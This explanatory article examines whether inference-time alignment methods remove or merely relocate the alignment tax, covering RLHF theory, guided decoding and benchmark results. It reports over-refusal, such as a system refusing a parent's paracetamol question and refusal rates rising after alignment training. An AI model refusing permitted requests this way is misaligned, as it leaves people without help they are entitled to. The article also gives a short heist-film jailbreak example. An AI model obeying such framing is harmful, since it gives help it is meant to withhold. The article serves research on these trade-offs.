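# Do Inference-Time Alignment Methods Remove the Alignment Tax or Relocate It?

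## The alignment tax, and what it would mean to remove or move it

An alignment tax is what developers give up, in ability or resources, to make an AI model behave as intended, compared with the same model without that work. The term is mostly used for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies usually align these models by training them further on examples and judgements of good behaviour, which can make them worse at things they used to do well. Inference-time alignment leaves the model as it is and changes its behaviour while it runs. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists among the advantages of this approach that the model keeps more of its original knowledge. Whether the approach removes the tax or moves it elsewhere depends a good deal on what counts as part of the tax.

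### How a language model writes an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so an answer of three hundred tokens takes three hundred runs. The program usually picks at random, weighted by the probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers.

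Training sets a model's weights, often billions of numbers, which then stay the same from one question to the next. Activations are the intermediate results that the model computes from its weights and the current text, and they change with every token. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a toy example. A model prompted with the list 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 63 gives a very high probability to 64 as the next token. A model trained on that list instead does not assign 64 a high probability straight away, though it picks up the counting pattern if the sequence continues. A prompt acts through the activations and its effect ends with the conversation, while training changes the weights and so can affect every later answer.

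A base model has learned only to predict text, so it may continue a prompt instead of following it. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, asked OpenAI's base model GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, one of them about a child with an imaginary friend, which is a plausible continuation of a web page but not a story. InstructGPT, which is GPT-3 after instruction training, wrote the story. The researchers chose prompts that would show this difference, but did not select among the outputs. To train InstructGPT, they had people write sample answers and rank the model's attempts, trained a reward model to predict the rankings as a score, and then used reinforcement learning to increase the score. This method is called reinforcement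 learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reward models are also important at inference time, and their scores are only a proxy for real quality.

### Where the phrase came from

The idea of an alignment tax predates the phrase. In *aligning adds time* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a careful project to build an aligned advanced AI would need at least 50% more time than a project cutting every corner, or two years more, whichever is less. One of his engineering analogies was that rockets would be far cheaper to design if nobody minded them exploding. Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a talk that the computer scientist Paul Christiano gave in August 2019, crediting Yudkowsky with the idea. Christiano described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". In a comment on Christiano's post *AI alignment landscape* (2019), Rohin Shah glossed it as "extra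 technical cost for safety". According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *alignment tax*, Christiano saw two responses, which were to find ways to pay the tax, for instance by persuading or coordinating the people who build AI, or to reduce it through technical work.

Askell and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, measured the alignment tax of a prompt made up of fourteen invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. They ran the same tests with and without the prompt before each question. On Python coding problems, the smaller models scored clearly worse with the prompt, while the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (weights) scored better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every model size, though changes in formatting affected the scores much more.

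One of the earliest published alignment taxes came from an inference-time method, a 4,600-word prompt. The prompt also filled more than half of the models' 8,192-token context window and, without special arrangements, used computing and memory on every answer. The researchers then trained the model to imitate its own prompted behaviour, which freed the space but brought back the need for training. Contractors who compared the two versions preferred the one with the actual prompt about 53% of the time.

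### A narrow sense and a broad one

Ouyang and colleagues used "alignment tax" in two ways in the same paper. In their results, it is a drop in scores on public tests of skills such as reading comprehension and translation. In their discussion, it is "an additional cost for aligning the model", and they worried that any technique with a high tax might go unused.

Machine-learning papers have mostly kept to the narrow sense. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, equate the tax with forgetting abilities learned earlier. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a subtraction, which in simpler notation is:

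$$T = S_{\text{before}} - S_{\text{after}}$$

Here $T$ is the tax, $S_{\text{before}}$ is the model's score on a set of general tests with its weights from before safety training, and $S_{\text{after}}$ is its score on the same tests with the weights that the training produced. $T$ is positive if training lowered the score and negative (a bonus) if training raised it. An inference-time method leaves the weights unchanged, so this definition gives a tax of zero whatever the method does to the answers. To get a meaningful number, one has to compare whole systems, the frozen model alone against the frozen model with the method running.

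In its broad sense, the alignment tax covers every disadvantage of aligning a system. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), by Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, separates lost performance from the effort and money spent on alignment and from the delay before release. The difference between the senses can be large. InstructGPT's main training run used 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, under 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3, according to Ouyang and colleagues. Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT's whole development cost, including staff and human labellers, was 5 to 20% of GPT-3's. *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Young, February 2026) still described the tax as widely discussed but never formally characterised.

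### Ways to change a model while it runs

Guided decoding alters the token probabilities at each step, usually using scores from a reward model or the probabilities of a second, already aligned language model. Sampling methods generate several complete answers from the frozen model and keep the one that a reward model scores highest, a procedure called best-of-N.

In-context methods put a few example exchanges, often with written instructions, before the user's question. The model then answers in the same manner as the examples.

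Activation steering compares a model's activations on contrasting texts, such as harmful and harmless requests, to find a direction in activation space associated with a particular behaviour. It then adds that direction to the activations, or removes it, while the model generates text.

In rewriting, a second model improves the finished answer. A filter checks the question or the answer and either blocks it or lets it through.

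### Five costs

In its narrow sense, the alignment tax is capability loss, meaning lower scores on tasks unrelated to the behaviour a developer wanted to change. For example, an assistant that has been made more courteous might wrongly split a restaurant bill it used to split correctly. Leaving the weights unchanged does not guarantee that a model keeps its capabilities. Pan and colleagues warn that methods that edit activations may harm performance on other tasks.

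Overhead is extra computing or waiting time per answer. The guided-decoding method in *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) increased one model's response time from about three seconds to about seventeen. For sampling methods, *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) points out that the number of samples is a fixed multiplier on the computing for each query.

An intervention is brittle if it fails when the prompt, language, task or setting differs from those it was tuned on. For example, a travel company's assistant tuned on short English questions may stop behaving carefully when a customer pastes in a long email in Portuguese. Pan and colleagues consider brittleness a general weakness of training-free methods, which cannot draw on large alignment datasets. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) observes that steering methods that take their direction from the model's own activations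 depend on the model still representing safety reliably. Retraining the model for finance or medicine may make that representation unreliable.

Coverage loss means that a system no longer serves some requests, languages or kinds of answer as well as it used to. The familiar form is over-refusal, as when a parent asks how much paracetamol is safe for a six-year-old and the system refuses to answer. Answers can also get worse without any refusal. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared aligned and unaligned versions of models in several languages. On prompts near the line between safe and unsafe, false refusals explained most of the lost usefulness. On other prompts, refusal rates hardly differed, but a substantial part of the loss remained.

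Models can also be susceptible to jailbreaks, which are prompts built to make them give help they are meant to refuse. For example, someone who was refused instructions for opening a neighbour's lock might ask for them as a scene in a heist film. Ordinary safety tests can miss this weakness. In tests by Pan and colleagues, Meta's safety-trained Llama-2-7b-chat resisted 99.8% of plainly malicious questions but only 37.6% of those rewritten as jailbreaks.

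### Removed, reduced or relocated

A method that barely changes a model will barely reduce its other abilities, so a fair comparison requires methods to produce equal gains in the intended behaviour. Lin and colleagues found that translation and reading comprehension declined as the reward rose during training, so stopping early preserves more of these abilities but achieves a smaller gain in reward. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) found, across four language models, that even interventions with similar effects on the value they targeted could change the models' other values in very different ways.

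The baseline is the tax that alignment training imposes for the same gain. An inference-time method removes the tax if it has no drawbacks of any kind, reduces it if the total falls, and relocates it if one drawback shrinks while another grows. The Alignment Forum's entry *Alignment Tax*, by markovial and others, calls removal the best case, in which nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system. Relocation can still be worthwhile. A bank might accept waiting two more seconds per answer for an assistant that remains good at arithmetic.

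Results from Pan and colleagues show how the tests work in practice. They added four safety methods, one at a time, to Llama-2-7b-chat.

| Method | How the survey classes it | Attacks fended off | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 37.6% | 5.1% |
| SafeDecoding | Fine-tuning (further training) | 94.6% | 54.4% |
| URIAL | Before decoding (examples in the prompt) | 66.6% | 15.9% |
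| SCANS | During decoding (activation steering) | 97.8% | 0.8% |
| RA-LLM | After decoding (checking) | 98.0% | 36.1% |

RA-LLM and SafeDecoding have similar enough results against attacks to be compared. RA-LLM refuses fewer harmless questions than SafeDecoding, which uses fine-tuning, though still about seven times as many as the untouched model. Its checks take time and presumably add overhead, so it relocates the tax rather than removing it. URIAL's gain is too small to compare with the others. SCANS refuses fewer harmless questions than the untouched model, so it may remove the tax, but these results come from a single model and include neither delay nor scores on unrelated tasks.

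The five parts of the alignment tax are hard to add up because they are measured in different units, including seconds, percentage points and the number of parents whose requests were refused. Adding parts that share a unit can still be informative. *HyperAlign* (2026), a paper on image generators, adds training time to the time per prompt multiplied by the number of prompts. For 1,000 prompts, its own method needed 8.83 hours, 8 of them for training, while a method that works only at inference time needed 66. Below about 120 prompts, the inference-time method takes less total time, so the faster method for a hobbyist can be the slower one for a company with millions of users.

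Leike proposed measuring lost ability by how much extra computing at inference time restores the score. If the aligned model must always write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. (Leike's other example, four answers on a tenth of all tasks, should come to 30%, not the post's 40%, since the first answer was needed anyway.) This conversion is useful, but sampling depends on base-model coverage, the probability that the frozen model already gives to good answers. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) calls this a fundamental limitation. If a model produces a good answer once in a thousand tries, a batch of a hundred will contain none about nine times in ten. The harm of refusing a parent's question about a child's medicine also has no fixed equivalent in computing. The developer pays for the computing and the parent bears the refusal, so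 any exchange rate between the two is a judgement about how much each one's loss matters.

Unmeasured costs pose a different problem, because readers can mistake missing results for evidence that there was no cost. For years, most studies of the tax measured accuracy. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2026) also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. It found that alignment training had made models severely overconfident and their outputs less varied. The choice of tasks matters just as much. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), a small model's score on extracting information stayed within five points of its original level after preference training. The model lost little on a task using the JSON data format but got far worse at a routing task. Testing only extraction would have shown little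 or no tax.

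## What alignment training costs, and what freezing the weights can save

How much an inference-time method can save depends on how much alignment training weakens a model's other abilities. In 2023 the loss looked substantial. Lin and colleagues took OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model they had already taught to follow instructions, and trained it to be more helpful and harmless. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, and the researchers trained it on the answers that a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, the model got worse at translation and reading comprehension throughout, while its answers to common-sense questions improved at first and then got worse.

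Besides stopping the training early, Lin and colleagues tried penalising large changes to the weights, training only a small number of added weights, and penalising outputs that differed from the original model's. These methods also preserved more of the old abilities but lowered the reward. Mixing in text from the model's original training protected reading comprehension well, but it did less for translation and common sense than averaging the weights from before and after RLHF. Averaging gave the best trade-off, though Lin and colleagues acknowledged that even their refined version of it did not eliminate the tax.

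### Measurements from 2026

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, OpenAI, June 2026) reports the most favourable recent result. The researchers compared two models that had received the same amount of reinforcement learning, but replaced 5% of one model's usual training data with realistic conversations in which it was rewarded for traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. That model did better on 44 of 53 alignment evaluations it had not been trained on, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53.

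It also lost none of the abilities they measured. Its score rose from 71.5% to 76.2% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 23.4% to 30.5% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. It also scored slightly higher on competition mathematics and instruction following, but those two gains could be due to chance.

Both models had gone through standard reinforcement learning, so the experiment measures the effect of adding alignment data to a training run that would have happened anyway, not the effect of the rest of the training. The alignment data also increased over-refusal. In everyday conversations, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. They rose more on the alignment evaluations, from 13.2% to 23.9%, but many of those evaluations include requests that a model should decline.

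*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (November 2026) recorded a far larger loss in a narrow setting. It trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, on 549 pairs of preferred and rejected answers about US company filings, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns directly from such pairs. The study ran the training eight times with different random seeds and compared average scores before and after.

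| Task | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting details from a filing | 97.50% | 96.95% | −0.55 |
| Writing a command in JSON | 98.75% | 95.23% | −3.52 |
| Routing a question to one of five labels | 93.75% | 63.59% | −30.16 |

The routing result varied so much between seeds that a single run could have shown a loss of anywhere from 17 to 45 points. The extraction result also depended on the scoring method. Partway through training, the model switched between ways of writing section numbers, such as "Item 1" and "1". Extraction at that point was 99% when both forms counted as correct, but would have been 62% under exact matching.

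This result comes from one small model, and most of the training pairs taught it to prefer long, detailed answers to short, vague ones, which has little to do with safety. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that studies of the alignment tax measure different things, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that usefulness must fall.

### Overconfidence, and the cost of repairing it

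Hu and colleagues measured how overconfident alignment training makes a model using the expected calibration error, roughly the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, Google's Gemma-3-12B scored 42.4% before alignment and 39.8% after, while its calibration error rose from 0.02 to 0.53. All seven models tested on MMLU-Pro became much more overconfident, including those whose accuracy improved. On GPQA, average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90% with no matching gain in accuracy.

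As a repair, they merged the weights of the base and aligned models, much as Lin and colleagues had done. Merging needs no further training and doesn't slow down the model's answers. The results for Gemma-3-12B include two tests of what alignment was meant to achieve. IFEval checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as a minimum length, and ToxiGen gives higher scores for less toxic behaviour.

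| Share of aligned weights | MMLU-Pro | Calibration error | IFEval | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (base model) | 42.4% | 0.02 | 19.4% | 43.2 |
| 50% | 44.1% | 0.27 | 47.5% | 43.3 |
| 90% | 41.4% | 0.43 | 76.2% | 58.2 |
| 100% (aligned model) | 39.8% | 0.53 | 77.1% | 86.4 |

The half-and-half merge scores higher on knowledge than either parent and has half the aligned model's calibration error, but it is almost exactly as toxic as the base model. Even the merge with 90% aligned weights keeps only about a third of the improvement on ToxiGen, and the equivalent merge of Qwen2.5-7B keeps none of it. In these results, correcting overconfidence by merging removes most of the safety gained from alignment training. Hu and colleagues describe merging as a way to get models that are both more capable and more reliable, and they warn developers to test any merged model for safety.

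### The distribution that training and decoding both aim at

RLHF usually combines the reward with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Let $p_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ be the probability that the original, frozen model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Let $r(x,y)$ be the reward for that answer, and let $p(y|x)$ be the probability that the new system gives it. The goal is to find the $p$ that maximises

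$$J(p) = \sum_y p(y|x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y p(y|x) \log \frac{p(y|x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

The first term is the average reward. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the new system and the frozen model give every answer with the same probability, and grows as the new system favours answers that the frozen model would rarely give. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes $\beta$, which must be positive, as the penalty for moving away from the frozen model.

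To find the best $p$, define a candidate:

$$p^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y p_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The candidate multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward, and dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the results add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(y|x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Put this in place of the reward in $J(p)$, and the terms in $p_{\text{ref}}$ cancel:

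$$J(p) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $p$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so $J$ is highest exactly when $p = p^*$. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this solution to statistical physics, where it is the Boltzmann distribution, and notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

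Suppose someone asks for a French translation of "the spare key is under the mat", and the frozen model has only three possible answers. The reward model gives high scores to a friendly tone and misses a mistake in the French.

| Answer | Reward | Frozen model | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct translation and nothing else | 1 | 60% | 41.3% | 21.2% |
| Friendly answer with a mistake in the French | 2 | 30% | 56.2% | 78.3% |
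| Rude reply | 0 | 10% | 2.5% | 0.5% |

For $\beta = 1$, the three products are $0.6 \times e^1 = 1.631$, $0.3 \times e^2 = 2.217$ and $0.1 \times e^0 = 0.1$. Dividing each by their total, 3.948, gives the percentages. Rudeness falls from 10% to about 3%, as intended, but correct translations also fall, from 60% to 41%. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the friendly mistake becomes almost certain.

Training and decoding are two ways to approach $p^*$. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the classic algorithm for RLHF, adjusts the weights to increase $J$. DPO rearranges the formula for $p^*$ so that a developer can train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) lists PPO and DPO as methods derived from this objective, then uses the same optimum to choose among answers at inference time.

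Several guided-decoding methods also start from it and leave the weights frozen, among them *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding* (2025) and *EXACT* (2026), which adapts answers to individual users. Best-of-N sampling can also move a system towards the same optimum.

### Target costs and collateral costs

In the translation example, a system can reach the optimum perfectly and still translate worse than before. Changing the weights did not cause that loss, so freezing them cannot prevent it. Let $S(p)$ be a system's score on general tests. The capability loss from training then splits into two parts:

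$$S(p_{\text{ref}}) - S(p_{\text{trained}}) = \underbrace{S(p_{\text{ref}}) - S(p^*)}_{\text{target cost}} + \underbrace{S(p^*) - S(p_{\text{trained}})}_{\text{collateral cost}}$$

The target cost comes from aiming for different answers. The collateral cost comes from training's other effects on the model, such as unintentionally making it forget vocabulary. A decoding method that uses the same reward model and $\beta$ as training has the same target cost, so freezing the weights can avoid only the collateral cost. Lowering the target cost requires a better reward model or a higher $\beta$.

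A developer can avoid this by switching an inference-time method off or running it only on some requests. A travel app could apply it to open-ended chat and skip it for translations, which would then be exactly as good as the frozen model's. Those requests would avoid the target cost too. The app must still recognise which requests are translations, and a user may hide a harmful request inside one. A company that uses training can do the same by keeping both the original and the trained weights and sending each request to one or the other, if it has the memory for two models.

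In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Both produced similar performance on the new task, but reinforcement learning preserved much more of what the model could already do. Forgetting depended on how far the model had moved from the original, as measured by the KL divergence on the new task. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the strength of that relationship as $R^2 = 0.96$, so the distance accounted for nearly all of the variation in forgetting. Because both methods performed similarly on the new task, much of the extra forgetting under supervised fine-tuning was avoidable without freezing any weights.

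Weight averaging provides similar evidence. Lin and colleagues applied their refined version to Zephyr-7B-β, a larger model trained with DPO, and its win rate against GPT-4 rose from 8.1% to 9.3%, its reading comprehension score from 37.5 to 38.9 and its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. These gains are small, but if preference scores and abilities can rise together, some of the ability lost in the original training was lost unnecessarily.

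The routing failure in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* also looks mostly like a side effect of the training. None of the preference pairs involved routing, and the training adjusted only 0.034% of the model's parameters. At the worst point, the model invented labels in the correct style, such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2, which a reward for detailed prose seems unlikely to encourage. A model that had learned to write at length might have answered routing questions with paragraphs instead.

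Losses connected with safety are harder to trace to a cause. *Who Pays More for Safety?* argues that ordinary benchmarks rarely trigger a model's safety behaviour, so a loss on them reflects side effects such as forgetting. To measure the effect of the behaviour itself, the paper uses harmless prompts that look sensitive, and compares four aligned models with copies that lack the internal direction associated with refusing. Even when both versions answered, the aligned models tended to give less useful detail. A decoding method that made a model equally cautious would presumably also reduce useful detail. But some of this loss seems avoidable without reducing caution, because alignment improved safety about equally in Chinese and English, yet reduced usefulness more in Chinese for most of the models.

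Overconfidence may also be partly a target cost. Suppose a frozen model gives 60% to one answer and 40% to another, and these probabilities are well calibrated. If the reward model scores the first answer one point higher and $\beta$ is 0.25, the optimum gives the first answer a probability of about 99%, even though it is still wrong four times in ten. Guided decoding that reached this optimum would be just as overconfident as a model trained to reach it, although the original 60% could still be read from the frozen model.

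### Where training and decoding miss the target

In practice, neither trained models nor decoding methods reach $p^*$, so the split is not clean. In theory, a smaller $\beta$ always allows a higher reward. In more than 20 runs of PPO, Lin and colleagues found that this held only down to about 0.05. Below that, the model collapsed before it reached its best reward, and suddenly began to refuse questions or write incomplete sentences. Their DPO runs also fell short, but less dramatically. The version that did best on the training objective earned slightly less reward than an earlier one from the same run.

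Trained models also tend to drop answers they should keep. If two answers earn the same reward, the formula for $p^*$ preserves their original ratio, so a model that gives only one of them does not match $p^*$. *ARMOR* (2026) found this kind of loss even with the KL penalty in place. A larger $\beta$ greatly reduced the KL divergence used in the penalty, but had far less effect on the divergence in the opposite direction, which is sensitive to answers the model has stopped giving.

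According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the collapse may occur because the network cannot represent $p^*$, and with a small $\beta$ the best it can reach may be a model that repeats a few high-reward answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, which is equally high whether a model gives one of the best answers or all of them. On this account, the KL penalty only limits the collapse.

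Decoding faces a different obstacle. Sampling from $p^*$ one token at a time requires knowing, for each possible next token, the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over all the ways the frozen model might finish the answer. No one can compute that average for answers of ordinary length, and *Collab* (2025) notes that guided-decoding methods have to estimate the values they need.

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) solves a token-by-token version of the problem, using the average reward of the possible endings. Averaging gives too little weight to a token that usually leads to a poor answer but occasionally to an excellent one. Errors like this can damage answers on unrelated subjects even when the weights are frozen. Prompts, activation steering and filters are not designed to approximate $p^*$, so the split is only a rough guide for them.

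Training can also have beneficial side effects. Hu and colleagues report that Gemma-3-12B solved 16% of the hardest problems in a competition mathematics set as a base model and 56% after Google's post-training. A developer who freezes the base model avoids the overconfidence but gives up this improvement, while one who freezes the post-trained model keeps the improvement along with whatever harm the training did.

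## Reward guidance at every token, measured against trained models

Decoding methods have to estimate how good an answer will be before the model has finished it. ARGS (alignment as reward-guided search) and controlled decoding do this at every token to move a frozen model towards roughly the same KL-regularised optimum as RLHF. In *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared both methods with models trained by DPO and PPO. The trained models got higher rewards and answered more than ten times as fast. Their own method, FaRMA, matched the trained models' reward but took about two and a half times as long per answer.

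### Scoring the next token

To choose a token, the program runs the frozen model once and keeps the $k$ most probable next tokens. It adds each candidate in turn to the text so far and runs a reward model on the result. Each candidate then gets a score:

$$\text{score}(v) = \log p_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y) + w\,V(x, y + v)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer so far and $v$ is the candidate token. $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen model's probability for $v$, and $V$ is the estimated value of the answer with $v$ appended. The weight $w$ sets the guidance strength and corresponds to $1/\beta$ in the previous section. The program either takes the highest-scoring candidate or turns the scores back into probabilities and samples from them.

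Suppose someone asks what to do about a neighbour's dog that barks all night, and the answer so far is "You could". With $w = 1$ and three candidates, the numbers might look like this:

| Candidate | Frozen model | Value | Score | Guided probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ignore | 40% | −0.5 | −1.42 | 15.3% |
| talk | 30% | 1.5 | 0.30 | 84.7% |
| poison | 5% | −4 | −7.00 | 0.06% |

A conventional reward model returns one number per text, so comparing $k$ candidates takes $k$ runs. With the ten candidates that Rashid and colleagues used, ARGS needed about 60 runs of the language model and 597 of the reward model to write an average summary of a Reddit post.

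A small reward model reduces the extra computation. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, estimated the increase from the sizes of the two models. With Llama-2-7B and a reward model about a twentieth of its size, scoring ten candidates adds 47% to the computation for each token. With GPT2-large, a much smaller language model, the same reward model adds 430%. But on a dialogue task, guided Llama did not match a model trained with DPO. GPT-4 judged the guided answers better in only 27% of comparisons and equally good in another 14%.

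### Valuing an unfinished answer

Preference data usually consist of complete answers, but ARGS uses a reward model trained on complete answers to score unfinished ones. Rashid and colleagues proved that this training does not determine the scores of unfinished answers. A reward model could fit its training data perfectly while returning zero for every unfinished answer and the correct reward only at the last token. Guidance would then have no effect until the answer was almost finished.

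Their remedy, PARGS, also trains the reward model on the openings of answers, and treats the opening of a preferred answer as preferred. The group's 2025 paper points out a flaw in this. Suppose the best possible answer shares its opening with two bad ones, and the training data compare each of the three with the same mediocre answer. The best answer wins and the two bad ones lose. The shared opening has then won only one comparison in three, so PARGS gives it a lower value than the mediocre answer's opening.

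Rashid and colleagues also give a counterexample to controlled decoding, which relies on the average reward of the possible endings. After opening A, the frozen model is equally likely to write an answer with a reward of 6 or one with a reward of −6. After opening B, it always writes an answer with a reward of 4. The values are:

$$V(A) = 0.5 \times 6 + 0.5 \times (-6) = 0, \qquad V(B) = 1 \times 4 = 4$$

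Guidance therefore favours B, although only A can lead to the best answer. Whether this is a mistake depends on how far the system may move from the frozen model. Under the KL-regularised optimum, the value of an opening is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$. For A, this is about 5.3 when $\beta = 1$, so the optimum favours A. It favours B only when $\beta$ is above about 3.

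FaRMA values an opening at the reward of its best possible ending, so A gets 6. No program could search through every ending, so FaRMA trains its reward model to obey a rule that links each step to the next:

$$V(x, y) = \max_{v} V(x, y + v)$$

Training alternates between two tasks. The first is ordinary reward-model training on pairs of complete answers. The second moves the value of an unfinished answer towards the highest value among its one-token extensions. Rashid and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, no opening gets a higher value than an opening of the best answer. In practice the values may be too optimistic, because the largest of many noisy estimates tends to be an overestimate and later guidance may fail to find the best ending.

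A conventional reward model would need one run for every token in the vocabulary to find that maximum. FaRMA's reward model is built like a language model but outputs a value instead of a probability for each possible next token. A single run on the text so far therefore scores the whole vocabulary, and generating each token takes one run of the language model and one of the reward model.

### Reward and waiting time

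Rashid and colleagues ran their main comparison on two tasks. The first was summarising Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the frozen model. The second was dialogue from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset, with a version of Pythia-2.8B already trained on example conversations. A separate reward model, not used for FaRMA's guidance, scored the answers.

The comparison also included CARDS, which checks segments instead of single tokens. The frozen model writes until it becomes uncertain about the next token, and the reward model scores the text so far. CARDS then keeps the new segment or has the model write it again. It runs the reward model only about 33 times per summary, but it runs the language model 305 times because it discards so much text.

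| Method | Weights | TL;DR reward | Minutes for 100 summaries | HH reward | Minutes for 50 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | Frozen | 0.98 | 2 | 1.18 | 2 |
| Controlled decoding | Frozen | 1.15 | 29 | 1.24 | 27 |
| ARGS | Frozen | 1.46 | 32 | 1.41 | 26 |
| PARGS | Frozen | 1.56 | 31 | 1.63 | 31 |
| CARDS | Frozen | 1.73 | 17 | 1.92 | 20 |
| FaRMA | Frozen | 2.05 | 5 | 1.80 | 5 |
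| DPO | Trained | 2.08 | 2 | 1.73 | 2 |
| PPO | Trained | 2.05 | 2 | 1.92 | 2 |

On summaries, ARGS took 16 times as long as the frozen model and achieved less than half of DPO's gain in reward. FaRMA, DPO and PPO were effectively tied, since their scores differed by at most 0.03 and the standard errors were around 0.15. The dialogue results are less precise because they come from only 50 prompts. CARDS and PPO had the same average reward on dialogue, and FaRMA and DPO were within about one standard error of them.

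CARDS can reach a higher reward if it runs longer. Rashid and colleagues set its target to DPO's average reward. With a much higher target, it scored 2.60 on summaries, well above DPO, but took 78 minutes. On dialogue, doubling an already high target increased the time from 50 minutes to 110 while the reward fell from 2.81 to 2.41.

An appendix repeats part of the comparison with a larger model, Zephyr-7B, on 50 prompts from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. FaRMA scored −1.20 in 11 minutes, DPO scored −1.22 in 5 minutes, and ARGS scored −1.35 in 48 minutes. The frozen model scored −1.62 in 5 minutes.

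Guidance can look better or worse depending on how well the trained model turned out. In the group's 2024 experiments with GPT2-large, PARGS scored 2.36 on summaries, far above the DPO-trained model's 0.81 but about the same as the PPO-trained model's 2.41.

### Variety, accuracy and the missing tests

CARDS matched PPO's reward on dialogue by generating almost the same answer each time it was given the same prompt. Rashid and colleagues generated ten answers to each prompt and compared every pair using ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in wording and equals 1 for identical texts.

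| Method | Overlap, TL;DR | Overlap, HH dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| CARDS | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| FaRMA | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| DPO | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| PPO | 0.20 | 0.42 |

Average reward does not measure this loss of coverage. Someone who asks for ten birthday messages would get the same message ten times with small changes. Training also narrowed the dialogue answers, though much less, and FaRMA did not narrow them at all.

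Varied answers can still be bad. Asked what could guide people to be morally good, FaRMA recommended *The Ethics of Autonomy* by John Rawls, a book Rawls never wrote. CARDS answered the same question with another question, followed by a passage about an HIV protein. In the paper's only summarization example, a woman complains that she always has to suggest plans with her boyfriend. In DPO's summary, he suggests plans more often than she does. FaRMA's summary contradicts itself about who suggests them, and PPO's is correct. These are single examples from small models, but they show that a reward score can miss errors like these.

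The paper reports no tests of knowledge, arithmetic, coding or any other ability unrelated to the reward, in either the main results or the appendices. It also reports no jailbreak tests and no count of harmless requests refused. The experiments show the overhead of guidance, but not whether freezing the weights protected any abilities that DPO or PPO damaged.

The 2024 paper comes a little closer by testing English-to-German translation. ARGS lowered Gemma-2B's translation score from 31.7 to 29.4, and PARGS raised it to 33.2. The margins of error are about 3.5 points, so both changes could be due to chance. The reward model was also trained on corrected translations, so translation was the target of the guidance rather than an unrelated ability.

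### When training becomes cheaper

DPO costs computing once, while guidance costs some for every answer. Guidance also has a training cost of its own unless a suitable reward model already exists. The number of answers after which DPO becomes cheaper is:

$$n = \frac{\text{cost of DPO training} - \text{cost of reward-model training}}{\text{extra cost per guided answer}}$$

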